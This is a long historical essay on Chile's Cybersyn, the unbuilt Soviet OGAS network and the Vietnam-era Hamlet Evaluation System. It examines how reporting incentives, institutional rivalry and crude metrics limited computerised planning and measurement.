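A team at the palace still had to condense 2,000 messages a day by hand into reports for senior officials, then send the officials' decisions back over the network. Silva valued the telex because, unlike a telephone call, it left a record that let people correct mistakes and see why things had happened. Ordinary telegrams also leave a record, so much of the advantage must have come from already having the machines and operators in place, with a direct line that bypassed the usual bureaucracy.

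The network remained useful after the strike. Until September 1973, CORFO staff drew up a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks, with charts, and carried it to the palace by hand. Its data were a few days old, while the government's earlier economic statistics had taken six months to collect.

### Late warnings and reluctant managers

A few days is slow for a factory manager, even if it is fast for a ministry that used to wait six months. After Monday's fire at the imaginary cotton mill, the program needs Tuesday's figure. With a 48-hour queue at the computer, its result would reach the mill on Thursday evening at the earliest, after the manager had spent three days dealing with the burnt looms.

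A cement plant received a warning of a coal shortage that its manager had already solved. The shortage had been real, so the case is not evidence against the statistical method, but the warning was useless to the manager because he had noticed the problem before the computer detected it. The warning might have been useful to a ministry that was receiving the same one from several plants at once, since that would have suggested trouble at the mines. Nobody has established how often warnings came too late.

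Managers had little reason to keep sending figures. Reporting took staff time every day, the analysis they got back covered events they already knew about, and a bad number could reach their superiors. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that reminding managers to send their data was very frustrating. He and Espejo had no authority to compel them, so the team sometimes won managers over by promising a free telex machine. Owners of private factories also asked to join to get one. Both groups seem to have wanted the telex much more than the analysis.

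Gaps in the reporting would also have weakened the analysis. If the mill sends nothing on Tuesday, the program has to wait for Wednesday's data to interpret Monday's drop in output.

Factory politics also hindered Cybersyn. Allende's coalition divided the posts of interventor (a state-appointed manager) among its parties without much regard to competence, and workers sometimes refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party. Some factories embraced the system. At Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, the interventor, Beca, was enthusiastic about Cybersyn and had been a director of the state computer company. When he left, the factory stopped all work on Cybersyn.

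### The factory's head start

Engineers were to set the waiting period before an alert moved up separately for each plant, and Beer called this "designing freedom".

In practice the factory lost its protected time to solve a problem alone, though accounts differ on how. According to the team's own telexes, which Medina cites in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, alerts went to the factory, the telex room and Espejo simultaneously. But in a 2002 interview, Benadof said that his office processed the figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors at all. The telexes are the stronger evidence because people wrote them at the time, but practice may have varied.

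The system's slowness probably made it more tempting to skip the waiting period, since a warning already several days old would have been of little use to CORFO after a further wait.

If a manager's superiors learn of a drop in output when he does, he may have to start explaining it before he has found the cause. It is hard to know how often officials in Santiago used this early notice to pressure a factory, because a telex about an alert does not record what anyone did next.

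### Workers, engineers and managers

Allende had told Beer that the system must be decentralizing, anti-bureaucratic and open to worker participation. The team planned simple operations rooms for the factories, with blackboards instead of screens, and drew up courses to teach workers to use the new tools. Its engineers had explicit instructions to build the factory models with workers' committees.

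An engineer named Kohn, who modelled textile factories, told Medina that engineers often condescended to workers, or ignored them and dealt with the managers. Some engineers avoided mentioning the project's politics to prevent disputes. The coup came before the courses could have much effect, and most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed.

The methods also favoured managers. According to *Frictions*, Gabella's manual instructed engineers to treat each part of a production process as a black box, recording what flowed in and out but not what happened inside. This is a sensible way to find a bottleneck, but it leaves out most of what the workers would want to report. Medina adds that the engineers' use of time analysis resembled Taylorism, the American system of timing and standardizing tasks that took decisions away from workers. She thinks the engineers could have unintentionally built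 that relationship between managers and workers into the software.

Mademsa is the best evidence on the other side. Beca recalled that charts of the factory's main indices motivated its employees, who used the numbers to argue for bonuses and to encourage collective output over individual results. This is one manager's account of his own factory, but it suggests that seeing the same figures as the manager could give workers something to bargain with, even if they had no part in designing the system.

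After the strike, Beer proposed that workers should control Cybersyn themselves. Medina notes that studies of participation under Allende found that workers' representatives tended to become a new class of privileged administrators, so giving "the workers" control could in practice have meant giving it to a few of them. Beer also assumed that the worker was a man in a factory. He was pleased that the room's large buttons would do away with "the girl" who typed for officials, although she was a worker too.

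### "Chile Run by Computer"

On 7 January 1973 the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, reported that the first computer system designed to control an entire economy had secretly gone into operation in Chile. The Chilean weekly *Ercilla* wrote of Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and the conservative magazine *Qué Pasa* warned that the government "Controls Us by Computer".

This was badly wrong about what existed. Four months later the system still reached only about a quarter of the nationalized enterprises, and many of those only in part. *Qué Pasa* made a better point when it asked whether the computers had studied inflation, shortages, the black market and the long queues. The indices covered none of these, only production inside factories, and by 1973 the government's worst economic troubles were outside the factories.

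Beer told sceptics who doubted that Chile could build the system that it used simple machines and relied on people at many points. He answered the political charge by arguing that centralization and decentralization were a false choice, since any organism needs some of both to survive. In a lecture that February he proposed "effective freedom", a calculable amount of freedom that had to stop short of endangering the whole. He conceded that an alert to higher management threatened a factory's freedom, but said that keeping silent might threaten the survival of the system.

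Espejo had already seen the weakness in this. When Beer sent the draft to Santiago, Espejo telexed back that social phenomena went beyond control and that "there is for instance the problem of power". He warned that if cybernetics ignored power, somebody might use it for repression. Beer replied that he could not write his next book in one lecture. But somebody has to decide how much freedom is effective, and the calculation does not show who that should be. On 1 March Beer told Espejo that accusations were arriving from Britain and the United States, but that Brazil and South Africa had invited him to build similar systems. The latter two countries had repressive governments, which evidently did not expect his methods to hinder them.

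### New tools for an old system

In April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and that only a few of the team understood the concepts behind it. People accepted the work to the extent that it made traditional management more effective. Kohn feared the result might simply be more bureaucracy.

Eight days later Beer circulated a paper called "On Decybernation", in which he complained that Chile was adopting his tools one at a time, without the organizational changes that gave them their purpose. He warned that this would leave an old system of government with some new equipment, and that tools separated from the rest of the design could become instruments of oppression. He had some evidence for this, since by his account members of the opposition parties had written to congratulate him on the design while rejecting its emphasis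 on workers' participation.

His description fits what had happened. The government had adopted the telex network, and the factory had lost its protected time without any change to the software. But his description is too convenient as an explanation of the project's difficulties. If only the complete system counts as a test, no partial result can count against the theory, and the complete system required Chile to reorganize its ministries and factories during a political crisis.

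His colleagues disagreed with him and with each other. Espejo wrote in May that ideological problems were secondary in the short term, and that the way to dismantle the bureaucracy was through models that produced effective economic solutions. Flores had concluded after the strike that no such system could deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices, the loss of foreign credit or the threat of violence. Beer had meanwhile extended his plans from production to distribution and consumption. Flores seems to have judged best what the system could do for a government that might soon fall.

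### The coup and what it cut short

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. Espejo and the project's coordinator, Toro, left CORFO carrying four packages of copied documents, which is one reason so much of the surviving evidence comes from the team.

The new rulers never ran Cybersyn. Officers questioned members of the team, as well as computer experts who had never worked on it, but could not make sense of the system and soon lost interest. One soldier took a knife and stabbed every slide made for the operations room. By 1975 the regime was selling most of the nationalized firms and had no use for a system designed to regulate them.

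Medina acknowledges that parts of her argument about Cybersyn are speculative, because nobody knows how it would have worked in the long run. The coup came before anyone had measured Cyberstride's accuracy or found out whether a faster link between the telex and the computer would have made the warnings timely, or whether managers would have begun to game the indices once their careers depended on them.

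Some of Cybersyn's problems arose before the coup and cannot be explained by it. While the government was still in office and supporting the project, managers neglected their reports, engineers bypassed workers, and staff sent alerts to everybody at once. More time might have corrected these habits or made them permanent.

### The comparison with Operation Condor

The writer Evgeny Morozov, who made a podcast series about Cybersyn, has likened its architecture to that of Operation Condor. Condor was a secret system through which South American military regimes shared intelligence and seized, tortured and killed political opponents across borders, as McSherry describes in *Tracking the Origins of a State Terror Network*. Chile's dictatorship hosted Condor's founding meeting in 1975.

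Like Cybersyn, Operation Condor linked scattered units to a central store of information so that people could act faster than ordinary channels allowed. According to The Nation (2025), Condor kept its central data and archives office in Santiago, and its members exchanged messages over an encrypted network called Condortel.

The evidence for a closer connection between Cybersyn and Condor is weak. Brazil, which joined Condor in 1976, supplied its communications network, Condortel, so that network did not grow out of the telexes in Chile's factories. Condor's operational command was to be in Buenos Aires, not beside the data office in Santiago. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor* (2025) includes the only known Chilean secret police document on the founding meeting, and the first declassified CIA document to name Condor describes it as a "cooperative arrangement" against subversion.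 Such records are better evidence of Condor's purpose than of who designed its communications.

The two systems also filtered information in opposite ways. Cybersyn's sparse daily production figures did not identify individuals, whereas Condor classified particular people and tracked them down. Both systems had a communications network and a central office, but these suit either purpose, so they are weak evidence that Condor descended from Cybersyn. The parallel gives some support to Beer's warning in April 1973 that such tools could serve oppression, but Cybersyn's figures lacked the names and addresses that Condor's planners needed.

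## The Soviet network that was never built, from ministry and party records

The designers of OGAS wanted far more data than the few daily figures Cybersyn collected from each factory, because the Soviet state set output targets for nearly every enterprise in the country and those targets had to be consistent with one another.

### Targets that have to agree

Suppose a country needs 110 tonnes of coal for its homes and 50 tonnes of steel for its buildings. Making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel. (These figures are illustrative.) The planner has two equations:

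coal = 110 + 0.5 × steel

steel = 50 + 0.2 × coal

The solution is 150 tonnes of coal and 80 of steel. A planner who ordered only 110 and 50 would leave nothing for the mines and steelworks to use themselves.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, input-output analysis, for whole economies. The calculation takes a minute for two goods, but Soviet planners had to account for many thousands, and they kept revising the plans. In October 1962 Viktor Glushkov warned in *Pravda* that without a radical reorganization, planning would occupy the entire adult population by 1980.

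A computer could do the arithmetic, but the steelworks would have to supply the figure of 0.5 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel. If its manager claims to need 0.7 tonnes, the computer will calculate correctly from the false figure and order about 169 tonnes of coal and 84 of steel. About 17 tonnes of that coal will pile up at the steelworks as the manager's reserve against late deliveries.

### How a rising target teaches managers to hold back

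Enterprises also gained from understating what they could produce. For example, a factory might be able to make 120 units in a normal year, but only 110 in the second year because a machine fails. Its manager earns 1,000 rubles for meeting the target and 20 more for each unit above it. If the factory meets its target, its output becomes the next year's target; otherwise the target stays the same.

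| Year | Target, full effort | Output | Bonus | Target, holding back | Output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 1,400 | 100 | 101 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 0 | 101 | 102 | 1,020 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 1,000 | 102 | 103 | 1,020 |
| Total | | 350 | 2,400 | | 306 | 3,060 |

The manager who holds back earns 660 rubles more, while the country loses 44 units of output. Holding back earns more only because the target rises. Had it stayed at 100 throughout, full effort would have earned 4,000 rubles and the same restraint only 3,120. A manager who expected promotion after one year would still do better to produce 120 and leave the new target to a successor.

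The cautious manager's reports are all true. An auditor who counted every unit would find 306, and a faster network would only deliver that number sooner. The manager conceals the factory's capacity, which Beer called capability, and counting the units it made does not reveal how many it could have made.

Harrison (2009), in *Forging Success*, confirms that the ratio of performance to plan determined the rewards and reputations of most Soviet managers. Managers therefore had an incentive to misreport their results, but the incentive alone doesn't show how many did.

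### Kitov's two letters

In January 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an engineer-colonel who had founded the Defence Ministry's first computing centre, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He proposed installing computers in large enterprises and government departments and eventually joining them into one system for managing the economy. He expected officials to resist losing their jobs, so he also asked for a special state body to carry out the reform. That December the government ordered new computers for planning and statistics but left out the network. The historian Slava Gerovitch tells the story in an essay reprinted in *Анатолий Иванович Китов* (Shilov and Kitov, 2021), a centenary volume that argues for Kitov's place in computing history.

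By then Kitov had sent a bolder letter proposing a single network of computing centres for the armed forces and the civilian economy. He reasoned that the military would need the centres' full capacity only in wartime, so in peacetime they could work on economic and scientific problems. He also criticized the Defence Ministry for adopting computers too slowly. The party's Central Committee passed the letter to the ministry for review. The ministry rejected the plan, and in June 1960 Kitov lost his party membership and his post.

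The official objection, also reported in Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, was that military and civilian work should not share facilities. This objection had some merit, since factories would have lost their computers in a war, just when they had to reorganize production. Gerovitch suggests that officers may also have feared being blamed for problems in the civilian economy. Kitov thought that powerful people were afraid of becoming unnecessary.

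Another computer designer, Isaak Brook, complained that the party had created a management system that reacted quickly but had no feedback. Officials at Gosplan, the state planning committee, treated his proposals as a revolt and forced him to retire.

### Glushkov's three levels

Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, at first had better luck. Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy head of government, supported him in November 1962. A month earlier an adviser to President Kennedy had warned in a secret memorandum that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics could give the country a tremendous advantage by 1970. By the end of 1964 a commission under Glushkov had drafted a network with local, regional and national levels. Later planners enlarged it:

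| | 1964 draft | 1975 version |
|---|---|---|
| National level | 1 head centre in Moscow | Not specified |
| Middle level | 50 centres in large cities | 200 shared centres in large cities and 2,500 for groups of enterprises |
| Local level | 6,000 centres | 22,500 centres in single enterprises |
| Cost | About 5 billion rubles | 40 billion rubles |
| Completion | 1975 | 1990 |

The cost per centre rose from about 0.8 million rubles to 1.6 million, so the eightfold increase came from more expensive centres as well as a larger number of them.

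Under the existing rules, the planning, supply, statistics and finance authorities each collected the same facts from an enterprise. Glushkov's commission wanted enterprises to enter each figure once, into central data banks that any authorized official could consult from anywhere on the network. No economic information was to circulate outside the network. The commission expected this system to stop officials from falsifying figures as they passed them to their superiors. It also expected to free about a million clerks and planners for work in production, while the state would have to train 300,000 specialists.

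Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments to limit theft and bribery. The president of the Academy of Sciences advised him to leave this out because it would stir up "unnecessary emotions". Glushkov sent the payments proposal to the party separately, and the leadership never approved it.

### Who stood to lose

The 1964 draft based the network's structure on the regional councils through which Khrushchev ran industry. After his fall that October, the new leaders abolished the councils and brought back ministries for each branch of industry, so the planned network no longer matched the organization it was designed to serve.

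A 1966 decree assigned the national network to the Central Statistical Administration and had each ministry build its own computing centres. The network was not built while the Administration and Gosplan argued over it. The statisticians wanted to organize it by region, which would have put them in charge. Gosplan wanted to organize it by groups of industries and objected to a network that only gathered statistics.

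Industrial ministries had the most to lose, because if Gosplan could look up a factory's figures directly, the ministry above that factory could no longer decide what Gosplan learned. Direct access could also expose enterprise managers. The Finance Ministry would have lost its separate reporting channel, and its head, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the project as a threat.

Glushkov tried to reassure the ministries with a new proposal, OGAS, under which each would keep its own system and a national network would connect them. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, he went to the Kremlin on 1 October 1970 to ask the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, for the money. The Politburo approved a reduced version. It gave Glushkov a modest directorate inside an existing committee instead of a powerful new committee, and it permitted computing centres and enterprise systems but not a national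 system of economic management.

According to rumour, Kosygin, by then head of the government, feared that the party's Central Committee would use OGAS to supervise his ministers. Gerovitch's source for this episode is the Russian original of Malinovsky (2010), *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, a history that is partly a memoir and includes Glushkov's own recollections. Glushkov dictated those recollections in hospital in early 1982, shortly before his death (*Спогади Віктора Глушкова*). The Politburo's decision is therefore better established than its members' motives, because much of the testimony about their motives comes from Glushkov, whose proposal they turned down.

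### Computers that could not exchange data

The ministries soon found that they could have computers without sharing data. Between 1966 and 1970, enterprises and ministries set up more than 400 management systems with no data links between them. The number of ministerial systems grew almost sevenfold between 1971 and 1975. Many used incompatible machines and programs, so connecting them later would have meant replacing much of what the ministries had just bought.

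Progress on the national network was far slower. From 1976 to 1985 the state opened 21 shared centres, about a tenth of the 200 in the 1975 plan, and they served 2,000 enterprises. Remote access did not work because lines kept failing and operating systems froze. Users brought punched cards to the centres and took away printouts, so they got computing power but not real-time reporting.

The armed forces had working networks for missile defence and early warning, but secrecy kept the technology from civilian engineers. Even without secrecy, such expensive and specialized equipment would have been hard to adapt for factories.

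### What the reports left out

Soviet officials used the word *pripiski*, or add-ons, for output that existed only in a report. Harrison studied summaries of 59 court cases from a campaign against false accounting in 1946 and 1947, and files on 88 cases that the party's control commission considered proven between 1943 and 1962. Where the files recorded the amount of false output, the median was 22 per cent of the plan in the court cases and 16 per cent in the party cases.

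A tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled the August plan, but it did not finish until 15 September. A regional party secretary found out but left the report uncorrected and told the director to finish September's plan by 5 October. The director reported success on 2 October but did not finish until the 15th. Between those dates, the minister awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. In December 1960, Cheliabinsk's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plastering, water and heating.

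Potatoes went missing in a similar way in Ovruch, Ukraine, where officials paid collective farms for 2,000 tons on the promise of delivery the following spring. By then the farms had consumed them. The farms paid a penalty at the retail price, which cost them 720,000 rubles overall, but on paper they had met the plan.

Harrison could count only detected lies. Sizes are available for 39 cases, and only five involved less than 4 per cent of the plan. But former Soviet officials told interviewers that small falsehoods were common and large ones dangerous. Harrison concludes that petty cheating was widespread and mostly escaped notice, so the typical lie was probably well below 16 or 22 per cent. If enterprises exaggerated by the same proportion every year, as the economist Alec Nove supposed, reported Soviet output would have been too high but its growth rate roughly right.

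Punishment depended on politics. During the four-month campaign, the courts convicted 242 people and sentenced four of them to death. The party commission usually gave only a reprimand or a demotion. A typical case had two or three accused, and local officials often helped them because their own careers depended on the same plan.

Glushkov's network would have stopped a ministry from altering a factory's figure after the factory had entered it, but it could not have stopped the tank factory's director from entering a false one. It might have exposed the potato fraud, since Harrison notes that such schemes left traces in the farms' worsening finances and in state shops' profits on food that nobody had bought. But the local leaders in Ovruch had arranged the scheme themselves, so an alert would have had to reach officials above them.

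Outsiders could not independently check the data. Treml, in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, recalls that Soviet economists could use only published or officially approved statistics, however distorted. Economists who favoured market reforms did question the data behind Glushkov's plans, arguing that computers would just turn bad figures into bad results faster. Managers in market economies also game their targets, but their customers can sometimes expose this by refusing to buy.

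### Lange, Hayek and the missing table

Economists argued about planning long before computers could do it. Ludwig von Mises claimed that without markets for factories and machines, planners would have no prices for comparing different ways of producing something. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, for example by raising the price of steel when it ran short and lowering it when it piled up. He later argued that a computer could solve the equations for these prices directly, which made the market's trial and error an outdated way to calculate them.

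Lange has turned out to be largely right about the arithmetic. A June 2026 simulation in Fernández Salguero's *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* ran 90 rounds of calculation on a network of 2,600 sectors in about a hundredth of a second. A real economy has far more products and its production methods keep changing, but solving equations like those for coal and steel is no longer the main difficulty.

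Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs do not exist as a complete set of data, because they are scattered among people who know their own circumstances and often cannot put that knowledge into words. Planners would face this problem even if everyone were honest. A foreman, for example, may know that one furnace works badly with damp coal but never have written it down.

Harrison's files show a different problem, since the tank factory's director knew how many tanks he had built. Training or better forms, which might help with knowledge that people cannot express, do not stop people from hiding what they know when they are paid to hide it.

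Lange's trial and error had an advantage over his computer, because a board that raises the price of steel when steel runs out is reacting to a shortage it can observe without trusting the steelworks. If a computer instead calculates everything in advance from the steelworks' figures, planners lose that feedback unless somebody also checks what happens afterwards.

### A simulated planner against simulated markets

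Fernández Salguero tested a planner against markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner saw demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, solved Leontief's equations and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted their output to prices over ten rounds. A "meta-market" had smoother prices and larger reserves. A scoring program combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption, under many different weightings. Lower scores are better:

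| Average loss | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten initial worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five test worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 further worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner won in every world. A search for conditions that would defeat it found none, though in one supply crisis its loss reached 96 per cent of the meta-market's under the least favourable weighting.

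Fernández Salguero explains that much of this advantage was built into the program. Because the program assigned firms to sectors at random, 61 of the 150 sectors in a representative world had no firm, and no firm could move into them. The planner knew how much each sector needed from every other, while the market's firms did not have to buy inputs. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Despite the paper's title, none of the planners was polycentric, meaning divided among several partly independent centres. The paper concludes that the experiment does not establish that planning is superior.

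For OGAS, the most important assumption is that the planner sees each sector's true capacity, so managers cannot hide any. In a separate test, simulated participants did exaggerate their needs, by 15 to 140 per cent, and penalties made this a losing strategy on average. But the penalties depended on an audit signal that tracked true need and was beyond the participants' influence, and a Soviet planner with such a signal would hardly have needed the enterprises' reports.

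### Why it was never built

Western analysts blamed poor modems, telephone lines and software. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, rejects this explanation because the military networks worked, and blames infighting between institutions instead. Gerovitch argues similarly that the Soviet Union overcame harder problems in its nuclear and space programmes. These arguments are persuasive that Soviet engineers could build a network, but less persuasive that they could equip thousands of factories. A census in January 1970 counted about 5,500 computers in the whole country, fewer than the 6,051 centres proposed in the 1964 draft. Technical problems would at least have made the network late and unreliable, as they did the shared centres.

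The leadership had good reason to hesitate over the cost, especially as the estimates kept rising and most of the benefit would come only at the end. But the ministries paid for hundreds of their own systems, so a shortage of funds cannot explain why those systems were incompatible.

Rivalry between ministries best explains why the network was never built. Each body supported the version of the network that it would control, and kept the computers it bought for its own use. The evidence includes decrees and the pattern of construction, so this explanation does not depend on Glushkov's memory.

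Excessive centralization is another explanation, compatible with rivalry. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of Peters's book, calls the planned network rigidly directed and contrasts it with the flexible American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Gerovitch has better evidence that ARPANET's launch in 1969 helped Glushkov's case, by giving him a new argument for OGAS, than the review has for its suggestion that the launch doomed the Soviet plan. The contrast in design still matters, because ARPANET could grow from a limited use. Its builders meant it for sharing computing power, and it grew because its users took to email. Glushkov and his colleagues believed that no part of their system could work well without the whole, so they had no small, useful version to start from.

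No national system ever ran, so the failure of OGAS is not evidence for Hayek's objection. The strength of the opposition also does not show that OGAS would have worked if the ministries had relented, because its figures would still have come from managers with reasons to lie or withhold information.

The ministries' own computer systems are the nearest thing to a test of the unbuilt network, and they provide evidence mainly about power. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) describes how cybernetics, which had attracted reformers after Stalin's death, came to support central management by the early 1970s. Glushkov's colleagues had feared that introducing computers piecemeal would strengthen the existing methods of running the economy. According to Gerovitch, they were right, because each ministry used its computers to tighten its control over the enterprises below it.

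## Scoring hamlets by computer in the Vietnam War, from the surviving data

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) covered almost all of South Vietnam for seven years. The US National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* describes monthly records from January 1967 to January 1974. Researchers can use these records to test how well the system measured the war, which they can't do for Cybersyn or OGAS.

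The American command needed such a measure because the war had no front line to show who was winning. In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary and a former president of Ford, asked the CIA for a computerized way to track "pacification", the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government. *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017) cites an account in which officials received the order on a Monday and had McNamara's approval by Friday. A team of three then designed and programmed the system in two weeks, according to *Sensing, Territory, Population* (Belcher).

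### From an adviser's form to a national percentage

An American officer advised the South Vietnamese authorities in each of about 235 districts. Every month he graded each hamlet in his district from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators. A hamlet could be anything from a few houses among rice fields to an urban quarter of 20,000 people. Nine indicators covered security, meaning the military activity of the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents), their political activity, and the hamlet's defences. The other nine covered development, meaning local government, health and education, and the economy. For economic programmes, E meant that none had started and A meant that most were well advanced and popular. The adviser also coded problems such as corrupt officials, and stated how confident he was in each group of grades.

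Provincial headquarters sent the forms to Saigon, where operators punched each hamlet's monthly data onto a single 80-character card. The computer counted an A as 5 points and an E as 1, and averaged all 18 indicators. According to NARA's table, an average of 4.50 or more earned the hamlet an A, 3.50 to 4.49 a B, 2.50 to 3.49 a C and 1.50 to 2.49 a D.

In an imaginary hamlet of 1,000 people, the nine security grades total 30 points, an average of 3.33, and the nine development grades total 37, an average of 4.11. The overall average is 67 ÷ 18 = 3.72, a B. The hamlet would get a C on security alone, but high grades for its school and clinic offset the lower grades for guerrilla activity. Officials counted everyone in A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure", so all 1,000 people would count toward the percentage that Washington quoted.

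| Stage | What remains of the hamlet | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's form | 18 grades, problem codes, confidence levels | Whatever he did not see, and who told him the rest |
| Punched card | The same, in 80 characters | Any explanation without a code |
| Overall average | 3.72 | Which indicators were bad |
| Letter | B | How close it was to a C |
| National percentage | 1,000 "relatively secure" people | The hamlet, its grade and the adviser's doubts |

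Eighteen grades can carry up to 41.8 bits of information, a single letter at most 2.3, and the division into secure and insecure at most 1. The computer kept the security and development averages separately, so an analyst in Saigon could have found this hamlet's weakness, but a senator or journalist who heard only the percentage could not.

### What the Army's study found

In 1967 the US Army commissioned the Simulmatics Corporation, an American research company, to test the system (study code ACG 60F). Pool, Fowler and colleagues reported the results in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968). Their teams interviewed advisers in 40 districts, 18 per cent of the districts that had an adviser. In 28 of these 40 districts, Vietnamese students separately interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials from 106 hamlets. Analysts converted the residents' answers into one set of HES grades and the hamlet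 chiefs' answers into another, then made a third set from their own judgement of both.

The table gives each set's correlation with the adviser's grades. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Compared with the adviser | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
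| Residents | 0.07 | too few answers | too few answers |

The adviser's overall grade came within one letter of the residents' grade in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, only slightly more than the 66.8 per cent expected by chance. When the two grades differed by more than one letter, the adviser's was nearly always the more optimistic.

Pool and colleagues nevertheless judged the system "basically sound" from the national level down to districts, and reasonably reliable for trends in security. They did not trust individual indicators for a single hamlet. The roughness of the comparison grades supports their judgment, because two rough measures of the same thing agree less closely with each other than either does with the truth. They also said that they were testing whether observers agreed, since they had no independent standard of truth.

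But the agreement with hamlet chiefs is weaker evidence than it looks. Three-quarters of the advisers named the district chief as a source for their grades, and 45 per cent named village and hamlet chiefs. If an adviser repeats what a chief told him and an interviewer then asks the same chief, the two grades will match even if the chief is wrong. The sample also contained no E hamlets and none under Viet Cong control, because interviewers could not safely visit them.

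Danger kept the advisers from visiting some hamlets too. In the districts they considered least secure, 7 of 11 advisers visited fewer than 60 per cent of their hamlets, compared with 3 of 14 in the most secure. The reports therefore relied most on hearsay in the places where Saigon most needed information.

The work was also hurried. Advisers spent an average of 12.3 hours a month compiling and grading. With 11,355 hamlets in 235 districts, that comes to about 15 minutes per hamlet, or 50 seconds per indicator, although they picked up much of the information during their other duties. Fewer than half had any training in Vietnamese. Among those who did, 14 of 16 came within one letter grade of the analysts' average for the district, compared with 6 of 12 of the others. Language training would be expected to help, but these groups are too small to prove that it made the difference.

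Seventy per cent of the advisers found it difficult to translate what they saw into the form's terms. Some gave a hamlet an E for medical care because no military medical team had visited, although people could easily reach a government clinic five kilometres away. The full instructions allowed for the clinic, but the worksheet did not mention it. After officials revised the form in mid-1967, between 68 and 91 per cent of advisers, depending on the region, changed some of their ratings in June. Some of that summer's change in the ratings must have come from the new form. Pool and colleagues proposed using an asterisk to show when an adviser had changed his mind about a hamlet that had stayed the same.

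### Careers and bad news

An adviser had a reason to report progress, because the superior who reviewed his grades also wrote his efficiency report. Everyone interviewed at the provincial level denied judging advisers by whether their scores rose or fell. Only one of the 40 advisers said that his superior's likely reaction affected his grades.

People rarely admit to inflating their reports, so the grades themselves are better evidence. Pool and colleagues found that grades did not rise steadily over advisers' tours, and that advisers were no more optimistic than the other raters about security but much more optimistic about development. They could not rule out that advisers recorded improvements and left declines unreported. They also warned that superiors, who knew little about events in the districts, might start to judge advisers by the scores as these became more prominent. Belcher,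 drawing on a 1972 review of the pacification programme, describes advisers as already under pressure to show improvement.

The system was of little use to the people who supplied its data. According to Young, it printed about 90,000 pages a month, but the Army's interviewers found almost no regional, provincial or district commanders who used it to manage anything. Some advisers complained that they never got back a detailed listing of what they had sent in. Cybersyn's factory managers had a similar complaint, but the advisers, as serving officers, could not stop reporting.

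### The figures before and after Tet

On 1 December 1967 Robert Komer, the head of the pacification programme, defended the system at a press conference in Saigon. Officials then described about two-thirds of the population as relatively secure. Belcher recounts how a journalist pointed out that the secure population had grown by 500,000 in a year, and that about the same number of villagers had gone into refugee camps. Komer did not deny that these might be the same people. He said that refugees coming into secure areas did improve the secure population, at least as far as security went.

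Suppose a district has ten hamlets of 1,000 people each, and six are secure, so 60 per cent of the population is secure. Bombing then destroys one of the insecure hamlets, and its people flee to a camp beside the district town, where they count as secure. The secure share rises to 70 per cent, although no hamlet has become safer and 1,000 people have lost their homes. George Allen, a CIA officer who had helped design the system, said in 1985 that it had started with 13,000 hamlets and that about 2,000 had disappeared, largely because American operations drove people out of the countryside.

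Two months after the press conference, communist forces attacked cities and towns throughout South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. The HES had given no warning. The share of the population it rated secure then fell to about 60 per cent in February 1968.

The system's defenders can reasonably reply that advisers graded the past month's conditions in the hamlets and did not forecast enemy plans, while Tet was largely an attack on towns by forces that had prepared in secret. The fall in grades in February is also evidence that they could go down when conditions got worse, which counters the charge that the figures were simply propaganda.

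It is a weaker defence of how officials used them. The designers had built the system to produce a nationwide indicator of progress, and a percentage that stays high while the enemy prepares its largest offensive is a poor indicator. One of the form's 18 indicators did cover part of this danger, Viet Cong forces from outside the village. But if the adviser in the imaginary hamlet had discovered a new enemy battalion nearby and cut that indicator from B to E, the hamlet's average would have dropped only from 3.72 to 3.56, and the hamlet would still have been rated B.

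In December 1968 Congressman John Tunney reported that the system could not give an accurate picture, and summed it up as "Garbage in, garbage out". Advisers left after twelve months, often without training their successors, and residents had good reason to fear answering a foreign soldier's questions about the Viet Cong.

### The second version, with facts in and grades out

The Defense Department had meanwhile hired a consulting firm to design a more objective score. From July 1969, a computer in Saigon calculated the hamlet grades that advisers had previously assigned. The advisers, their subordinates and South Vietnamese officials supplied the data by answering 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly.

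This was meant to reduce bias in two ways. Under the old form, an optimistic adviser could call a hamlet's economic programmes "more advanced" without saying anything false, but his temperament would have less effect on his answer to a factual question. And if two advisers reported the same facts, their hamlets would now get the same grade.

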